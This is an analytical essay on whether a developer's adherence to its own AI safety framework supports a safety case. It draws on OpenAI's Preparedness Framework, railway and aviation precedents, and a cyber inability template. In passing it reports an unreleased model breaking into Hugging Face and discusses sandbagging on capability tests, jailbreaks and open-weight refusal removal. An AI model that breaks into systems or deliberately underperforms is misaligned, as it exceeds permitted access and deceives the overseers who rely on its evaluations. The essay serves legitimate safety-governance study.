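# Safety frameworks as the basis of safety cases: what must be shown beyond adherence

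## What safety frameworks and safety cases are

A safety framework is an AI developer's organisation-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its advanced AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that one particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. A company writes its framework before it knows what its next models will be able to do. It would write a safety case when deciding whether to go ahead with a model it has built or is about to build. By then the company may well have followed its framework fully, and the question is how much this adherence supports the argument that the model is safe.

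The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add further safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm from a system that has the ability. Developers usually derive the thresholds from threat models, which describe step by step how a system could lead to a given harm, such as a person with little training using a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon.

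### A framework in use: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example with unusually clear levels. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

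Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
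| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

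OpenAI may release a High model to the public only once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have security controls while developing the model. The details differ by area. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company, while one rated High in self-improvement needs only security controls. Critical models need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI had not yet worked out what would be sufficient at that level when it wrote the document, so the rule in all three areas is to halt further development until it has.

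To place a model on this scale, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. If a model is over a threshold, the staff also write a Safeguards Report, which maps each route to severe harm onto the safeguards meant to block it and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI applied the scheme to two models, Sol and Luna, in its *GPT-5.6 August update* and treated both as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

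This is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it will change the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company said that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the company's first Critical model but still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. Version 2 therefore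 appears to be the latest published text, though OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. A separate document covers the company's legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from older industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules for the product. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively, and safety cases were developed as the alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and applies the method to AI. It divides a safety case into four components (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence)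 and sketches an invented example.

The scope identifies the system and its operational context, meaning who has access, by what route and with which safeguards. In the sketch, the system is a neural network with one trillion parameters. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts a member of staff. The scope also includes the argument's assumptions, which can expire. The developer in the sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some additional training. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

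The objectives define what counts as "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues define the risk as unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This is a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the developer or a regulator will accept. Whatever number it uses, an objective has to concern the outcome, so "the design follows the standard" and "we tested the system with the best available techniques" do not qualify.

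The arguments form a hierarchy of claims that, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. The developer breaks this argument down into a set of red lines for dangerous abilities and argues that the system crosses none of them. Each claim needs supporting evidence, which includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of consulting experts about where the red lines should lie, the test results and the code that produced them, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much the system could improve after release. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch to show the form of a safety case and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound, even for near-term systems.

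Safety cases are demanding because the system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, if a model's automated test results stay below preset thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may find that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The release can then proceed because the tests found no signs of danger. In a safety case, that result would not be enough until the developer explained why the tests would have found the danger if it existed. The difference is smaller once a model reaches High, because OpenAI must then satisfy itself that the safeguards are sufficient before it deploys the model, and a Safeguards Report already resembles part of a safety case.

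According to the leading proponents, no one has yet produced a complete safety case for an advanced AI system that specialists would accept as rigorous. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said that full and correct safety cases were not yet possible because researchers did not know how to make robust arguments that such systems are safe. That post is more than a year old, but in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. That does not establish how close they come to the standard of other industries.

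Side by side, the two documents differ in almost every practical respect:

| | Safety framework | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All of a developer's advanced models | One system in one operational context |
| When the developer writes it | Ahead of the models it will apply to, with periodic revisions | Ahead of a major decision about the system, with updates as the system or its use changes |
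| What it claims | That the developer will look for certain risks and respond to them in certain ways | That this system is safe enough in this setting |
| Who reads it | Staff who carry it out, the public, governments | A reviewer, then whoever decides: managers, a board or a regulator |

### Why a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk

Frameworks mostly run on capability thresholds, while the objective of a safety case is a limit on risk. The difference matters because ability is only one of the things that determine how likely a harm is. A rough formula for deliberate misuse makes this visible. Let *N* be the number of people who seriously try, in a year, to cause a mass-casualty event with the model's help. Let *p* be the share of them who get past the safeguards, and let *d* be the chance that the model's help turns such a person's attempt into a success. The expected number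 of disasters per year that the model causes is then about

*N* × *p* × *d*.

A capability threshold constrains only *d*, and only loosely. Take some invented values: 100 people try, and *d* is one in a hundred million. Without safeguards *p* is 1 and the result is 10⁻⁶ per year, ten times over the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. If safeguards stop 99 of the 100, the result falls to 10⁻⁸, ten times under it. If the model then becomes popular and 10,000 people try, the same model with the same safeguards is back at 10⁻⁶. Its abilities have not changed at any point. (The formula also leaves out accidents and harm that a misaligned model might cause by itself, which would need terms of their own.)

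When a model is over a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the model's level of ability, the threat model, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have already deployed. OpenAI does not set a numerical limit on the likelihood of harm it will accept. Its standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the group has to decide what that means in each case.

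A second gap lies between the threshold and the test. A capability threshold is described in words, such as "meaningful help to a novice", which no automated test measures directly. OpenAI tests for proxies instead, and sets in advance the score on each test that indicates a model may have crossed the threshold. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding better ways to elicit a model's capabilities after release. A low score is therefore indirect evidence about a capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

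Developers still have a good reason to work this way, because they can test what a model does before they release it, but nobody can observe the yearly frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Adherence, adequacy and the question between them

Suppose a developer tests a new model and it scores below every threshold in the developer's framework. The staff ran all the tests the framework prescribes, the designated committee read the results, and the framework calls for no extra safeguards. Does that show the model is safe to release?

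A safety case based on adherence shows that the developer followed its own safety framework for a particular system. Whether the model is safe also depends on the framework's adequacy, meaning that following it keeps risk at an acceptable level. A developer could adhere perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the framework's thresholds are too high, its tests miss abilities that users later discover, or it has no threshold for some harms. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not covered persuasion since 2025, when OpenAI removed it and began handling it through other policies.

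The same distinction applies to external review, in which people outside a company assess its claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. Outsiders with that kind of access could check whether a company followed its framework or whether the framework was good enough, but a favourable answer to one question would not answer the other.

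There are four main views of what a developer has to show. The most permissive is that adherence is enough, because the developer decided what counts as acceptable when it wrote the framework. Buhl and colleagues hold that adherence can form the basis of a safety case only if the developer also justifies the framework. A more demanding view is that the case should argue directly from the risk, with the framework as at most one piece of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a definition from safety-critical industries that is close to this view, and Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company periodically argues how large the risks from its models are, partly take this approach. The fourth view, held by sceptics of safety cases in general, is that the added argument gives false confidence, because adequate safety cases are very hard to write and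 reviewers can easily miss the flaws in weak ones.

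## The view that showing adherence is enough

On the most permissive view, a developer only has to show that it followed its own framework. This view has some merit, though it can seem to set a low standard. A rule written early has advantages over an argument written late, and in some industries following a written standard counts as showing safety.

### The case for deciding in advance

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form of such a rule: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place. Karnofsky (2024), in a later Carnegie paper, adds that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. The conditional form makes it easier to commit early. When the Carnegie Endowment published its primer, it considered even the most powerful models too weak to pose catastrophic risks, so a company could accept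 a strict condition that did not yet burden it.

Setting thresholds early matters because a company may be under pressure to launch by the time it writes the safety case. Suppose a launch is planned for next month. The company has spent heavily on the model, competitors are about to release theirs, and the people who must write the safety case know which conclusion their managers hope for. They also have a lot of freedom, since a safety case can use any argument that seems to fit the system. If a test result is worrying, they can look for a reason why the test exaggerates the danger, and they may well find one they sincerely believe. A threshold published a year earlier leaves them less room. If the score exceeds the threshold, the company has to add the safeguards, delay the launch, or publicly change the rule.

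Most frameworks attach such consequences to their thresholds. Of the twelve METR examined, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But all twelve also provide for their own revision, so a developer about to hit a limit can move it. A defender of adherence can reply that a public revision is at least easy to notice, unlike a doubtful premise deep inside a long technical argument. This reply is fair if somebody outside the company is watching and the company faces some consequence for the change.

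### Fixed rules compared with safety cases

Buhl and colleagues compare two ways a regulator could check whether a developer manages risk well enough. The regulator can set specific rules, such as which tests the developer must run, or it can let the developer choose its own methods and ask for a safety case. Their comparison concerns rules that governments set, so the last column below adds what would change if a company wrote its own.

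| | Specific rules from a regulator | Safety case | Rules the developer writes for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Easier, because rules are usually public, clear-cut and fairly short | Harder, because the case may be long, technical and partly confidential | Easier only if the company publishes its results as well as its rules |
| Consistency | High, because compliance is a fairly objective matter | Lower, because the regulator's judgement plays a key role | High within one company, low between companies |
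| Cost to the developer | Often lower, unless badly written rules demand needless work | Often higher | Low, because the company chooses the work |
| Gaming | Rules may have loopholes | A weak case may pass a subjective review | The author of a loophole may also benefit from it |
| Undue influence | Industry may lobby the rule-makers | Reviewers have more room to do favours | The company has nobody to lobby |
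| Expertise | Regulators know less than developers about what works | Developers use their own knowledge | Developers use their own knowledge |
| Keeping up to date | Rules may lock in outdated practice | Developers can adopt new methods | The company can update quickly, or weaken quickly |

The main reasons to prefer rules are scrutiny, consistency and cost. Cost is the weakest reason here. Buhl and colleagues expect only a handful of well-resourced companies to build the most advanced systems, and these companies can afford a bespoke argument for a product that might cause a catastrophe. Consistency is a stronger reason, because a manager cannot quietly hold a favourite project to a lower standard if the company applies the same thresholds to every model.

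The benefit for scrutiny depends on how much of a framework consists of rules. An outsider with access to the records could check whether OpenAI's staff ran the automated tests and compiled a Capabilities Report. Checking whether they followed the instruction to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is much harder, because that is a judgement about outcomes. Buhl and colleagues recommend using safety cases to support such claims. The parts of a framework that are easiest to check tend to concern procedure, and a developer still has to make an argument to show adherence to the rest.

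Writing its own rules does free a company from two of the problems that regulators face. It knows its models better than a regulator does, and it can correct an outdated rule without waiting for a legislature. But the ease of correction cuts against the best reason for having the rule at all. A commitment that its author can revise in a few weeks does not bind that author very tightly in the month before a launch. (Some laws now oblige developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes a breach more costly but still leaves much of the content to the developer.)

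### Railways: when following a code counts as showing safety

European railway law contains the clearest precedent for the permissive view. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how a company proposing a technical, operational or organisational change to a railway must assess it. The company first decides whether the change is significant, considering the worst credible consequence of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and whether it could monitor the change afterwards or undo it. If the change is significant, the company must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards and show, in any of three ways, that the associated risks are acceptable.

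- **Codes of practice.** The company follows a written set of rules that controls the hazard when people apply it correctly.
- **Comparison with a reference system.** The company compares its system with a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe in use.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The company estimates how often the hazard will lead to harm and how severe the harm will be, in numbers or in words, and compares the result with criteria based on European or national law.

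In a hypothetical example, a train has a new door-control system, and one hazard is that a door opens while the train is moving. If a recognised code covers the locking of train doors, the manufacturer can follow it. If the same doors have run for years on similar trains, the manufacturer can rely on a comparison with those trains. If no code covers the control system and no other train uses it, the manufacturer has to estimate the risk explicitly. It may combine the methods and use a different one for each hazard. The independent assessor is not allowed to dictate the method, though railways often use explicit estimation for complex or innovative changes.

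Legally, once a suitable code controls a hazard, the risk from it "shall be considered acceptable". Adherence is therefore enough for that hazard, and the company does not have to analyse the risk further or produce its own argument that the code keeps it low enough.

The code has to earn this status, however. The European Commission set three conditions:

1. The railway sector must widely recognise the code. If it does not, the company has to justify the code and the assessor has to accept it.
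2. The code must be relevant to the particular hazards in the system under assessment. Successful use in similar cases is enough to show this.
3. Assessors must be able to obtain the code on request.

Even then, the company must verify that the code is relevant and identify any point at which the system departs from it. If the company takes a different approach, it must show that the alternative is at least as safe. An independent assessor must also examine how the company applied the process and the results. The assessor may belong to the company but must be competent and independent, and normally needs accreditation or official recognition.

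Reference systems have to meet similarly strict conditions. The older system must have an acceptable safety record, still qualify for approval today, and have functions, interfaces and operating conditions similar to those of the new one. AI developers already make a similar comparison. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, considers the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have deployed. Under the railway rules, though, a company would have to show that the older system was acceptably safe, not just that it was on the market, and that the new one was at least as safe wherever the two differed. New AI models often differ from older ones in the abilities that cause concern.

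### Aviation software: the argument behind DO-178C

Aviation offers a second precedent in DO-178C, the standard for airliner software from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015), compliance with its predecessor, DO-178B, was the primary way to gain regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. A developer who follows DO-178C does not have to argue separately that the standard is adequate.

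DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose malfunction could be catastrophic, Level E has no objectives, and the levels in between have more objectives as the potential effect becomes more severe. The developer is fairly free in how it meets the objectives, because the activities in the document are suggestions and the developer may propose others. But the developer must produce evidence, such as plans, test cases, test results and records that trace each requirement through to the code.

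The document gives little explanation of why meeting these objectives makes software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a longer report from NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructed the missing explanation. They expressed it as an assurance case, a generalisation of the safety case that can also deal with properties such as security. They stayed close to the wording of the standard, avoided guessing at reasons it did not give, and asked FAA staff and other specialists whether they had captured it faithfully. Their argument for Level D, the least critical level with any objectives, runs roughly as follows:

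1. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft system makes sure that the requirements for the software include everything needed for safety.
2. The software developer turns these system requirements into more detailed software requirements, and shows that nothing went wrong in the translation.
3. The developer shows that the finished program satisfies the software requirements.
4. Therefore the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

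A second argument supports confidence in the evidence. It covers planning, checks on the verification itself, version control, quality assurance and contact with the certification authority. At Level C the developer must also work out lower-level requirements and check that the program satisfies them. Level B requires many of the checks to be done independently, and everything Level A adds supports confidence in the evidence.

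The argument draws a conclusion about safety from evidence about correctness. This would generally be a mistake, since a program can meet its specification and still cause an accident. Holloway and Graydon consider the step justified in aviation only because of the separate safety assessment. That assessment supplies the requirements and sets the criticality level, and software developers must report back to it any new requirements they introduce. If the system requirements are bad, following DO-178C may only produce a correct implementation of them. The standard alone would therefore not be enough where software developers usually write their own requirements.

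This limitation matters a great deal for AI because developers normally write their own capability thresholds. A capability threshold in a framework works roughly like a system requirement in aviation software, since both fix in advance what will be checked later. Evidence of adherence then corresponds to evidence of correctness. At OpenAI, the excerpts in METR's comparison show that the Safety Advisory Group both approves the threat models behind the thresholds and later judges whether a model has crossed them. The rules do not come from a separate process comparable to the aircraft safety assessment.

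The reconstruction also turned up a weakness in DO-178C. At Level D, the developer has to show that its software requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced back to them. At Level C it must also show that they are verifiable, among other things. The standard contains no explanation of why the shorter list is enough for Level D but not for Level C. The committee that wrote it had tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. Its members largely agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but much less on why, and less still on which objectives belonged at which level. Holloway and Graydon suspect that such gaps help explain why different assessors demand different things from applicants. So even a mature standard may not be applied as consistently as people expect fixed rules to be.

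They also found that they could not judge in the abstract whether the supporting arguments were adequate, because that depends on what the evidence for a particular project contains. They therefore see wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. Following the standard matters a great deal in aviation, but someone still examines what it produced in each case.

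Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid reached a similar view in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013). They compared two ways a developer could gain assurance in the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, building an assurance case and following prescriptive guidelines, and concluded that the two complement each other. An explicit argument remains useful even when the developer follows a prescriptive standard, because it shows how the evidence supports the claim that this particular software is safe. The study is a worked comparison of one example, so it cannot show which approach leads to fewer accidents.

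### How far the analogy holds

Railways and aviation therefore support a qualified version of the permissive view. A company can rely on adherence when others trust the process that produced the rules, the rules have worked on similar systems, and the systems change slowly enough for that experience to remain useful. Developers' frameworks do not meet any of these conditions well.

A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE worked on DO-178C from March 2005 to November 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. Each AI company, by contrast, writes the framework it has to follow. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, half cover automated AI research, and all include safeguards for deployment. This overlap could in time develop into a recognised code, but at the end of 2025 the differences were still large. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity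 and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. A model that automates AI research could therefore pass under one company's framework without being assessed for a risk that another company's framework covers.

The companies also draw their lines in different places. OpenAI places a model at High, the lower of its two thresholds, if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Microsoft reserves its top level, Critical, for models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled actor to develop and deliver a known threat. The descriptions differ and the labels trigger different safeguards, so they don't show that either company is stricter overall. But an outsider cannot assume that "below the threshold" means the same thing across the industry, the way an assessor can with compliance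 with a common railway code.

AI safety frameworks have much less experience behind them than DO-178C. The first version of DO-178 appeared in 1982, so the committee that finished DO-178C could draw on almost thirty years of use. The first AI framework is from September 2023, and a rough calculation shows that even a clean record since then would prove little. If a type of disaster has not occurred in *n* years of observation, and the risk is constant, statisticians can rule out with 95% confidence only yearly rates above about 3/*n*. Even if twelve developers had each followed a framework since the first one appeared, and none had caused a mass-casualty event, the record would cover fewer than 40 developer-years. It would exclude only rates above about 0.075 a year, or one disaster every 13 years per developer. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is 10⁻⁷ a year for one system,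 which is 750,000 times lower. The actual evidence is weaker still, because the models have become more capable over the period and the risk has presumably not been constant.

No industry proves that it meets its strictest targets by counting disasters. The European Commission defines a failure as "highly improbable" if it happens at most once in a billion operating hours, and by the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure. Railways and airlines can instead learn from long use of similar equipment, including many lesser failures that show where a rule is too weak. AI developers are beginning to collect lesser failures too. OpenAI, for example, decided to change its framework after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. A code matures through this kind of learning, though the change is also evidence that the code is not yet mature.

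**How stable the technology is.** Nineteen years passed between DO-178B and DO-178C, and the new edition was an update rather than a rewrite, with supplements for newer programming techniques. Only sixteen months passed between version 2 of OpenAI's framework and the company's announcement that it would change the document again. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology moves this quickly, and a company that refused to revise would be more worrying. But experience with last year's models under last year's rules is weak evidence about this year's. Buhl and colleagues think regulators will likely find it hard to specify rules for the most advanced AI, because the systems are novel, general-purpose, poorly understood and without standard designs.

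Adherence may still count as evidence for some hazards. The railway rules accept codes one hazard at a time, and the same could be done for AI. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft is probably the best candidate, because much of it is ordinary computer security, where engineers have established practices and long experience of real attacks. A small update to a widely used model might qualify by comparison, if the developer could show that the older model was acceptably safe and that the update did not add dangerous abilities. Neither route is available for the harms that capability thresholds mainly address, such as a new model's help with biological weapons. For those harms, a developer's framework is like a railway code that the sector does not widely recognise. A company may still use such a code, but it has to justify it and persuade an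 independent assessor to accept it.

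## The view that adherence counts only if the framework is justified

Buhl and colleagues' view of AI frameworks resembles the railway rule for unrecognised codes. A developer may base its safety case on its own framework, but it must also justify the framework. For instance, the developer could argue that the model crosses none of the framework's capability thresholds, or that it has put in place the safeguards it promised. It must then explain why a model that meets these conditions avoids unacceptable risk. If the case relies on thresholds, the developer must defend where it set them and argue that systems below them are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

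### Two premises

The argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

- **Adherence (A):** this system meets the conditions in the developer's framework.
- **Justification (J):** any system that meets those conditions in this operational context poses acceptable risk.
- **Conclusion:** this system poses acceptable risk in this context.

An adherence check supports only the claim that the developer followed its framework. The reviewer looks at test scores, committee decisions and a list of working safeguards, and all of these would look the same under a framework whose thresholds were far too high.

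The argument works only if both A and J are true, so doubt about J limits its strength even when A is nearly certain. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in A and 70% confident in J. At best, A is true whenever J is, and the reviewer can be 70% confident that both are true. At worst, A and J are never both false, so the 5% and 30% doubts add up and leave 65%. (If A and J are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%.) An auditor who checked every record and found no fault could raise confidence in A to 100%, but confidence in both would still be only 70%. Raising confidence in J to 90%, with A still at 95%, would bring confidence in both to between 85% and 90%.

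These figures measure how well the argument supports its conclusion, but the system may be safe for other reasons. J covers every system that meets the conditions, so it could be false because of a flaw that doesn't affect this one. Suppose the reviewer thinks the argument has a 66.5% chance of holding and that, if it fails, there is still an 80% chance that the system is safe. The overall chance of safety is then about 93%. Buhl and colleagues accept that, in theory, people could trust a system for good reasons that are hard to write down, though they find it hard to imagine such a case in practice. Since the reviewer initially presumes that the system is unsafe, a developer that wants credit for those other reasons has to put them in the case.

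Even 93% may be much too low when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose that, if the reviewer is wrong about the system, the probability of a mass-casualty event is 10⁻⁴ a year. A 7% chance of being wrong then adds 7 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the reviewer's overall estimate, which is 70 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The chance of being wrong would have to be less than one in a thousand for the added risk to fall below that limit.

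Buhl and colleagues say that early safety cases could use proxies such as capability thresholds as their objectives. This seems to weaken their requirement, because if "safe enough" simply means "below the thresholds", the conclusion follows from A alone. But they also say that reviewers should assess a developer's choice of objectives. To do that, a reviewer has to decide whether being below the thresholds is a good enough stand-in for acceptable risk, which is the same issue as J. They expect objectives to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

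### What J contains

J is too broad to defend in one piece. A writer would have to defend at least six narrower claims:

1. The framework covers every severe risk that the system could pose.
2. The thresholds are low enough that a system below them poses acceptable risk.
3. The tests would detect a system that crossed a threshold.
4. The safeguards are sufficient for a system above a threshold.
5. The setting in which the developer deploys the system is one for which the framework's conditions make sense.
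6. All of this stays true for as long as people use the system.

If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six claims, their confidence in J could be as low as 70%, and is about 74% if the claims are independent. A justification can therefore be quite weak even when every part of it looks strong.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model is above the framework's threshold for biological weapons and below its threshold for cyberattacks. The framework requires the developer to train such a model to refuse dangerous requests and to monitor its own service for misuse. The developer does both and offers the model through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's computers. A year later it also releases the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer has followed the framework both times, but the writer of the safety case would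 find J much harder to defend for the second release.

| Claim | Model offered through an API | Model released with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant risks are covered | The developer must consider misuse by customers and harm that the model might cause by itself | It must also consider modified copies that run where nobody supervises them |
| Thresholds are low enough | The model's limited cyber ability must be safe in the hands of customers whom the company can ban | The same ability must be safe in anyone's hands |
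| Tests would detect a crossing | Testers must get as much out of the model as customers could with clever prompts and supporting software | Testers must also match what a well-funded group could achieve by training the model further |
| Safeguards suffice | Refusals and monitoring must stop nearly all serious attempts to get help with biological weapons | Users can train the refusals away and run the model without the monitor |
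| The context matches | The company controls access, as its framework assumes | The company has given up that control |
| The claim holds over time | The company can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model | The company cannot recall the copies |

With the same values as before, *N* × *p* × *d* gives a rough estimate of 10⁻⁸ disasters a year if safeguards on the API stop 99 of 100 people. With open weights, all 100 can remove the safeguards, and the estimate rises to 10⁻⁶. If further training also makes the model's help five times as effective, the estimate reaches 5 × 10⁻⁶, and an adherence check would not detect any of the increase from 10⁻⁸.

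Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a safety case to specify whether the developer will release the weights and to list the changes that would require an updated case, such as wider access or further training. Feakins and colleagues note that developers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case until they retire the system.

The claim about tests also depends on how a company runs them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks differ in how often developers must test their models and in how large a buffer they leave between test results and the threshold. A company that tests rarely and leaves no buffer may adhere to its framework as fully as one that tests every few months and acts well before a threshold. But it has no such margin to point to, so it has to argue that its model will not gain a dangerous ability between tests.

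To keep defending the claim, a developer needs information from after the release. If the case assumes that refusal training blocks 99% of dangerous requests, Buhl and colleagues would have the developer track the actual rate. They suggest updating the case at regular intervals or when an event might undermine it, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that apply a similar idea to training. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the company must have a plan to pause all related training runs immediately if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. A company can do this with a model on its own computers, but once it has released the weights, it may learn that its argument was wrong and have no way to act on it.

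### A justification written out: the cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out much of such a justification for cyberattacks, in the form of an inability argument. Each broad claim splits into narrower ones until some piece of evidence can support them directly. At most of these splits the developer also has to defend a side-claim, for example that the narrower claims leave nothing out. The argument proceeds roughly as follows:

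1. The overall objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A complete case would divide this by area, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The developer would have to show that it had missed no major area, and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template develops only the part on cyberattacks.
2. Cyberattacks are either conventional or novel. Testers can list conventional attacks and check whether the system can help with them, but they may not be able to foresee novel ones. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.
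3. The developer describes conventional attacks with threat models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests at least the easiest threat models, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
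4. The testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set of exercises covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The developer argues that failure on these exercises is a good sign of failure in real attacks.
5. The developer sets a passing mark for each set of exercises. Experiments or expert estimates indicate how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, and therefore which score would amount to real help.
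6. The testers run the exercises. They may let the system work alone, give it some human guidance, or measure how much it helps human participants. Independent reviewers can check the results for errors.
7. Finally, the developer argues that the scores reflect the system's full ability. The testers must have tried hard enough with prompts, tools and extra training, and the system must not have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

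A hypothetical example shows why the later steps matter. Non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%, so the developer sets the limit at 40%. In a trial, non-experts who use the system solve 25%. This is below the limit, so under many frameworks the developer would have nothing more to do. But if the participants were students working for a small fee, determined attackers might solve 45% with the same system. The developer would have adhered fully to its framework, but its conclusion that the system cannot help a non-expert attack infrastructure would be false. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to consider how well participants match real attackers in skill and determination.

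In this example, the score of 25% is the evidence for A. Most of the other steps explain why a score below 40% would mean the risk is acceptable. Some of these steps overlap with adherence, because a framework may specify which exercises to run or how hard testers must try. The developer then has to defend those specifications as part of J.

Goemans and colleagues also attach "defeaters" to the argument, reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's threat models may omit them. An attacker with a private collection of software flaws may be able to train the model better than the testers could. The developer may hesitate to withdraw a profitable model in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues suggest partial remedies for some of these problems,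 such as outside validation of the tasks, work with national cybersecurity authorities and cautious thresholds, but leave others open.

Some claims of completeness have no evidence behind them, such as the template's assumption that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might underestimate a system. Goemans and colleagues think such uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for AI safety cases. Their template therefore does not establish J, even for cyberattacks. However, a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can use the template to point to the step that seems weakest, which is hard to do with a bare list of test results.

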